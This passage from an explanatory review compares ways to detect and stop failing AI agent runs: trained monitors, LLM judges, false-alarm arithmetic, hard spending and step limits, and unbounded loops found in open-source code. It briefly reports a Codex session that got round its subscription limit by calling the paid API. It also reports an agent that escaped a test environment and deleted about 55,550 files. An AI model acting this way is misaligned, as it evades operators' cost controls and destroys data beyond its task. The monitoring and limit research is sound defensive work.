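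Every task in the PrefixGuard tests also appeared in its training data, so the network may have partly learned which tasks usually fail rather than what a failing run looks like. Huang and colleagues have not measured its performance on new tasks or new agents, and Dubey's failed transfer between models is a reason to expect worse performance there.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, needed the most detailed labels. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to read the run after every step and either let it continue or raise an alarm that names the step and agent at fault. Each failed run in the training data needed a label for the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction could have led to success. They got these labels either by inserting an error into a successful run or by having GPT-5.4 propose the step in a failed run and vote on it. The resulting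 dataset is AFTraj-2K, on which Dubey's monitor did so badly.

In a test on 332 runs, AgentForesight raised an alarm in 125 of 163 failed runs (77%) and in only four of 169 healthy ones (2.4%). Of the 125 alarms, 50 came at the decisive error and 44 one step later. Ordinary training on the same labels produced a model that was almost as good at finding the exact step but flagged 37.9% of healthy runs. The researchers' more elaborate training therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

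The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 2.4% in everyday work. The researchers removed every successful run that contained a tool error, but 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied had recovered from at least one error. Three of AgentForesight's four false alarms came in maths problems where an agent noticed an apparent mistake and corrected itself. Healthy runs with a few failed commands would probably trigger more false alarms.

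Commercial models without special training did far worse as judges. On the same healthy runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised a false alarm in 43%, Gemini 3 Flash in 68% and GPT-4.1 in 86%. These rates are compatible with the 5.2% that Dubey measured, because a judge that reads a run after every step has many chances to be wrong. If each reading independently has a 5.2% chance of a false alarm, a run of eleven or twelve steps has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

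Judges are also slow. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an average of 25.8 seconds per check, which would add about five minutes to an average run if the agent waited for each check. GPT-4.1 took 3.6 seconds and cost $3.69 per 1,000 checks, or about $424 for 10,000 average runs. Longer runs would cost disproportionately more because the judge, like the agent, rereads the growing history at each step. AgentForesight took 1.03 seconds on a data-centre chip that its operator has to own or rent.

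The main results come from different data, so the table is a guide to requirements more than a ranking:

| Monitor | Labels needed | Time per check | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's monitor | Healthy runs | Under 1 ms per step | 54% | 17% |
| Trajectory Guard | Healthy runs, plus artificial failures for the threshold | 32 ms per run | 91% | About 5% |
| PrefixGuard | Final outcome of each run | Not reported; no model call | 56–93% | About 7–13% |
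| AgentForesight | Decisive error in each failed run | 1.03 s per step | 77% | 2.4% |

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with acceptable test results can produce mostly false alarms in use, because failures are often much rarer there than in the test. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, of which 100 (1%) fail and 9,900 are healthy. At the rates Dubey measured, the CUSUM monitor would catch 54 of the failures and raise 1,683 false alarms (17% of 9,900). Only 54 of its 1,737 alarms, or about 3%, would be correct.

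In general, if a share *r* of runs fail, and a monitor catches a share *d* of failures and flags a share *f* of healthy runs, the share of correct alarms is

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If 30% of runs failed, as in many benchmarks, the same monitor would be right 58% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, the other monitors also produce more false alarms than correct ones:

| Monitor | Failures caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms correct |
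|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's monitor | 54 | 1,683 | 3% |
| PrefixGuard on TerminalBench, predicting eventual failure | 88 | 1,079 | 8% |
| AgentForesight | 77 | 234 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge at every step | 87 | 4,277 | 2% |

A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if Dubey's monitor caught every failure, only 6% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at the current detection rate, it could flag no more than about 0.55% of healthy runs, roughly a thirtieth of the measured rate.

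A false-alarm rate that low is also hard to confirm. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* healthy runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Dubey's rules flagged none of 64 healthy runs in the second test, so their true rate could be as high as 4.6%, or about 450 false alarms in 9,900 runs. The format rule flagged none of 1,825, which lowers the upper limit to about 16 false alarms in 9,900 runs. Showing that a monitor stays below 0.55% takes about 550 healthy runs without a false alarm.

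How much a false alarm matters depends on how the company handles it. If a person spends five minutes on each of the 1,737 alarms, the review takes 145 hours. Suppose an AI judge screens the alarms first, performing at the rates Dubey measured and making errors unrelated to the monitor's. About 30 correct alarms and 88 false ones remain, which a person can review in under ten hours. But the judge also dismisses about 24 of the 54 failures that the monitor caught, and the monitor missed another 46.

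## Whether hard limits make detection unnecessary

Because monitoring raises so many false alarms, a company might prefer to skip it and set a hard limit on the steps, time, retries or money each run can use. The run ends when it reaches the limit.

### The case for limits alone

A limit needs no baseline, no labelled failures and no refitting when the company changes models. An agent can't override a limit with anything it writes, whereas Qwen3-8B looped as often with reminders as without them. The surrounding program checks a limit before the next charge, while an alert may have no effect until someone reads it. At the ledger agent's average pace, a $50 limit would have ended the run in about four seconds.

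Limits also give the worst case in advance. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove a formula for runs in which a failure at a later step can send work back to an earlier one. If step *i* may take at most *m*ᵢ attempts, and the whole run may send work back at most *R* times, the total number of attempts is at most

(*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ)

A run with ten steps, up to three attempts per step, and two chances to send work back can take at most 90 attempts. If each attempt can cost at most 20 cents, the run can cost at most $18.

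Simple code can enforce a spending limit. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested a four-line counter that estimates the cost of each call beforehand and refuses any call that might exceed the budget. The counter kept spending within the budget in all 30 single-agent runs. But the estimate has to be cautious, and Khan's default was four to six times the actual cost, so the counter might refuse a 2-cent call with 5 cents left. The guarantee is also weaker for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the usual cap on output doesn't cover.

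Limits can also catch attacks designed to avoid a monitor. Zhang and colleagues created seven artificial attack records and ran their defences on them. In one, each prompt was 9,999 tokens longer than the last, just under the prompt-growth monitor's threshold. A limit on prompt size stopped that attack at the third turn, after it had spent about $0.10. The spending limit was $0.10, and none of the seven attacks spent more than $0.105 before a defence stopped it.

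This argument is strong, but it holds only if a limit covers every costly loop, good work can finish within that limit, and harm grows with the quantity being limited.

### Loops that no limit covers

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for missing limits in 6,549 open-source agent projects written in Python. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's code without running it:

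1. It finds every place where the code calls a model, runs a tool or adds to the agent's history.
2. It links these places into a graph, including links that the agent framework creates behind the scenes.
3. It looks for cycles in the graph that could keep spending money or lengthening the context.
4. It checks whether a fixed limit covers each cycle.

The tool found 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 narrowed them to 74. Two of the researchers then reviewed those by hand and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects:

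| Pattern | Loops |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
| Calling tools repeatedly | 16 |
| Agents talking to each other | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 |
| A message that starts the agent again | 7 |
| An agent that runs, delegates to or evaluates another | 5 |

One of the loops was in an NVIDIA example project for a virtual assistant. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. It can do this any number of times, and the context gets longer with each try.

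A loop can also have a limit in the wrong place. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns, but a second model evaluates the result and restarts the agent whenever the result falls short. Each new attempt gets another ten turns, so the limit never ends the outer loop. An exit condition that the model controls doesn't limit the loop either. In the open-source project Bisheng, one loop continues as long as the model keeps requesting another web search.

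The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned, probably in part because many frameworks set a limit by default. But static analysis misses some cases, and Hou and colleagues confirmed seven more loops that two other methods had flagged and IAL-Scan had not. The tool covers eight frameworks, and it doesn't look for runs that make no progress within a limit that is far too high. On the other hand, it can't detect a spending cap set on a provider's account, and the study doesn't show that any of these loops has run forever, only that they could.

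Zhang and colleagues' audit found at least one safeguard in only 17 of 95 tool servers. Nine servers limited repetition, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited prompt size and one limited cost, but none had all four limits. These results support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence about agents because most of these limits belong in the program that runs the agent. The audit also couldn't cover settings that exist only where a server is deployed.

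Even people who work on limits can leave them unenforced. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own work, they found six limits that it declared but didn't enforce. Their formula also depends on the whole run sharing one allowance for sending work back, which is easy to get wrong. If each step has its own allowance, two steps can keep sending work back to each other forever, because each return restores the other's attempts.

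Agents working in parallel can overspend a shared budget. If $10 remains and five child agents check the balance at the same moment, each may see enough for an $8 job, and together they could spend $40. Khan found this kind of race in 11 of the reports in a catalogue of budget problems and reproduced it in all 30 test runs. A counter that let only one agent at a time check and update the balance prevented it in all 30.

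People can remove a limit without noticing. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, CEO of the software company Maxio, paid for coding sessions from a prepaid wallet. The wallet charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, so an empty balance never stopped the agent. Many of his staff had spending limits, but he didn't. He noticed the cost of a weekend's work when he happened to look at his usage dashboard over dinner.

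An agent can also get round a limit. The Codex session that wrote a program to call OpenAI's paid API did so after reaching its subscription limit, which worked as intended.

### Limits that stop good work

Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five consecutive tool turns on 60 legitimate runs that each needed 8 to 12 steps. The limit interrupted all 60 at the sixth turn. This was inevitable given the length of the tasks, but it shows that a limit can stop legitimate work when tasks run longer than its designer expected.

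A more flexible rule enforced the turn limit only when the context was growing suspiciously. It interrupted none of the 60 runs, although a separate $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven of them. The full set of defences still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The researchers designed the rule using the same 60 runs, so it might do worse on others.

They then tested spending limits alone on 24 other tasks, using Mistral Small 4. One version had a fixed budget of $0.10. The other started with $0.10 but raised the budget to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. The surrounding program checked the milestones, so the agent couldn't raise its budget just by claiming progress.

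| | Fixed $0.10 | Released by milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the budget | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per run | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost per completed task | $0.183 | $0.123 |

Each of the nine interrupted runs had reached nine of its ten milestones. The fixed budget lowered the average bill but raised the cost per completed task by about half, because the company paid for almost all the work in those runs and got nothing usable from them.

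The test doesn't show that checking milestones caused the improvement. The second version could also spend up to 60% more, and a flat limit of $0.16 might have done just as well. The order of the runs may also have affected the result. Eight of the nine interruptions came when the fixed budget went first, and fixed-budget runs that went second got a much larger share of their input from the cache, which made them cheaper.

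A generous spending limit interrupts very few runs. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports 1,397 runs of an agent called SPELL on four benchmarks, with limits of $3 to $10 per task. None reached its limit, and the most expensive cost $2.66. OpenAI's Codex ran the same tasks without a limit, and only four of its 1,397 runs cost more than SPELL's limit for the task, all of them on command-line tasks.

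But a limit high enough for the longest healthy runs also lets a stuck run waste a lot. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code imply that a time limit sparing 999 runs in 1,000 would let a typical task go on for 60 times its usual length. Choosing that limit also requires a baseline, which removes one of the advantages of relying on limits alone.

Reaching a limit doesn't show what went wrong, or even that anything did. In *RADAgent*, each step of the DNA analysis could use up to 200 tool calls. In six cases the agent reached that limit although the step's output files were already complete. A program that checked the files on disk marked those steps as successful, so they didn't have to be run again.

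### Damage that costs almost nothing

A spending limit prevents harm only if the harm rises with spending. Suppose an agent has a $5 token budget and a payment tool that charges a customer $400. Each attempt costs 3 cents in tokens. The first charge works but the confirmation doesn't arrive, so the agent tries again. By the fifth charge, the customer has overpaid by $1,600 and the agent has spent 15 cents. The budget allows 166 attempts, or $66,400 in charges.

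In one real case, an agent followed pointers out of a test environment and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. A time or spending limit that allows an hour of legitimate work would not have stopped it.

Hard limits can cap the harmful effect itself. The payment service can allow one charge per invoice, and a clean-up can allow no more than the 7,300 deletions that its owner expects. These limits are often better than any monitor because they can block the first duplicate charge or the first unexpected deletion. But somebody has to know the right number for each task and how to count it. A limit of 7,300 deletions also wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong 7,300 files.

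A hard stop can also cause damage. If an agent moves money by debiting one account and then crediting another, stopping it between the two steps leaves the account balances wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues' system reserves part of each budget so that a stopped run leaves a written handoff. The handoff helps the next person or agent find the unfinished work, but it doesn't complete the transfer. Before starting such an operation, the program should set aside enough budget to finish or reverse it.

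### What an alarm adds

Long before an agent reaches a limit, an alarm can prompt it to finish, let it try again from an earlier point, or end the run. The simplest response is a reminder like the one that ended 12 of 14 loops in *RADAgent*. Of the 12 steps where those loops occurred, eight succeeded and four failed, including all three attempts at a step that combines DNA fragments into a catalogue. The other two loops ran to the limit of 200 calls. The limit would eventually have ended all 14 loops, but the reminder saved the remaining calls in 12 of them.

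*AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes a similar decision after every round, not only when an agent repeats itself. It chooses between calling more tools, writing the answer from what the agent has already found, and stopping. A step limit doesn't distinguish between the situations that call for each choice. Suppose a user asks for a hotel's price and its cancellation policy. If the agent has found only the price, it needs another search. If it has found both but its draft mentions only the price, it should rewrite the draft. If the draft covers both, it should stop.

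A model checks the draft against a summary of the evidence and reports whether the answer is complete, what is missing and whether another tool call is necessary. The program stops when the checker finds the answer complete and no other tool call necessary, and either the last two rounds were nearly the same or the checker's confidence is high enough. The program also limits the number of rounds in case the checker never reaches that conclusion.

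The researchers compared the full system with a version that lacked these controls:

| Benchmark | Average rounds, with controls | Average rounds, without | Accuracy, with controls | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 3.4 | 7.4 | 93.8% | 61.2% |
| Open-Agent-Trace | 4.2 | 6.9 | 94.9% | 58.4% |

Better stopping probably doesn't explain all of the gain in accuracy. The version without controls also lacked the step that rechecks and completes the answer, and that step could improve accuracy by itself. The reduction in rounds is easier to attribute to the stopping decisions. Checking took at most 3.6% of the total response time.

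The checker had a precision of 84% and a recall of 91% on 96 hand-labelled requests, which were chosen to include many hard ones. Zheng and colleagues' test for similar rounds compares wording, not meaning, so an agent that rephrases a search can get an extra round.

An alarm can also lead to a repair. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong results and reran each from its last fact-gathering step. A plain retry repaired 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving any figures, repaired 45%. Adding the figures didn't help, as the repair rate was then 36%, even though 26 of the 55 hints contained the correct total. After Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons, naming the failed check was the only one of five methods that clearly beat a plain retry.

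Across all 120 runs in the test, this repair raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and broke no correct run. However, the alarms came from the simple rules that recalculate a total, not from the CUSUM monitor, and most of the mistakes were in the answer, so these results provide little evidence about repairing failures that build up over many steps.

A smaller test with the behavioural monitor was closer to that problem. Dubey injected five kinds of failure into 25 live runs and tried to repair every run that raised an alarm. Repair worked only for abrupt changes of goal, where four of five runs recovered. It failed for loops and cascades of tool errors, because a broken tool returns the same bad result on every retry. For those failures, the gain came from ending the run early. All five loops stopped at step 10, whereas earlier loops had run to step 30.

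Stopping a 30-step run at step 10 saves more than two thirds of the cost, because each call reprocesses the previous results. In the earlier worked example of a growing context, a run of 10 calls would process 87% fewer input tokens than a run of 30. A fixed ten-step limit would save just as much on a loop, but it would also end every healthy run that needed more than ten steps.

Going back to an earlier step restores only the agent's context, so it doesn't bring back a deleted file or refund a payment. After a destructive retry, an agent that restarts from an old context may repeat the damage because it no longer has a record of what it did. The program should check the state of the outside system before it lets such a run continue.

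### When an alarm is worth its cost

Suppose a company already has a limit on every run and is deciding whether to add a monitor. If *r* is again the failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, and *s* is the average loss that a correct alarm prevents, the monitor saves more than it costs when the average cost of handling a false alarm is below

*r* × *d* × *s* / ((1 − *r*) × *f*)

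Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs get stuck, and that each stuck run would spend the full $5 its limit allows. If a monitor stops a stuck run after $1, it saves $4. At the rates Dubey measured, the CUSUM monitor would catch 54 of the 100 stuck runs and save $216, but it would also raise 1,683 false alarms. It therefore pays for itself only if a false alarm costs less than about 13 cents. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the monitor and of handling correct alarms.

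That is enough for an automatic reminder or a quick check by a cheap model, but not for a person to read the trace. AgentForesight's lower false-alarm rate would raise the figure to about $1.30, not counting the cost of running its model at every step.

A monitor can save more when failures do damage that the limit doesn't cover. If each correct alarm prevented $1,000 of damage to customers' data, the same CUSUM monitor would save $54,000, and the company could afford to spend up to $32 on each false alarm. That would pay for an engineer to spend a few minutes checking the run, which the program would have to pause in the meantime.
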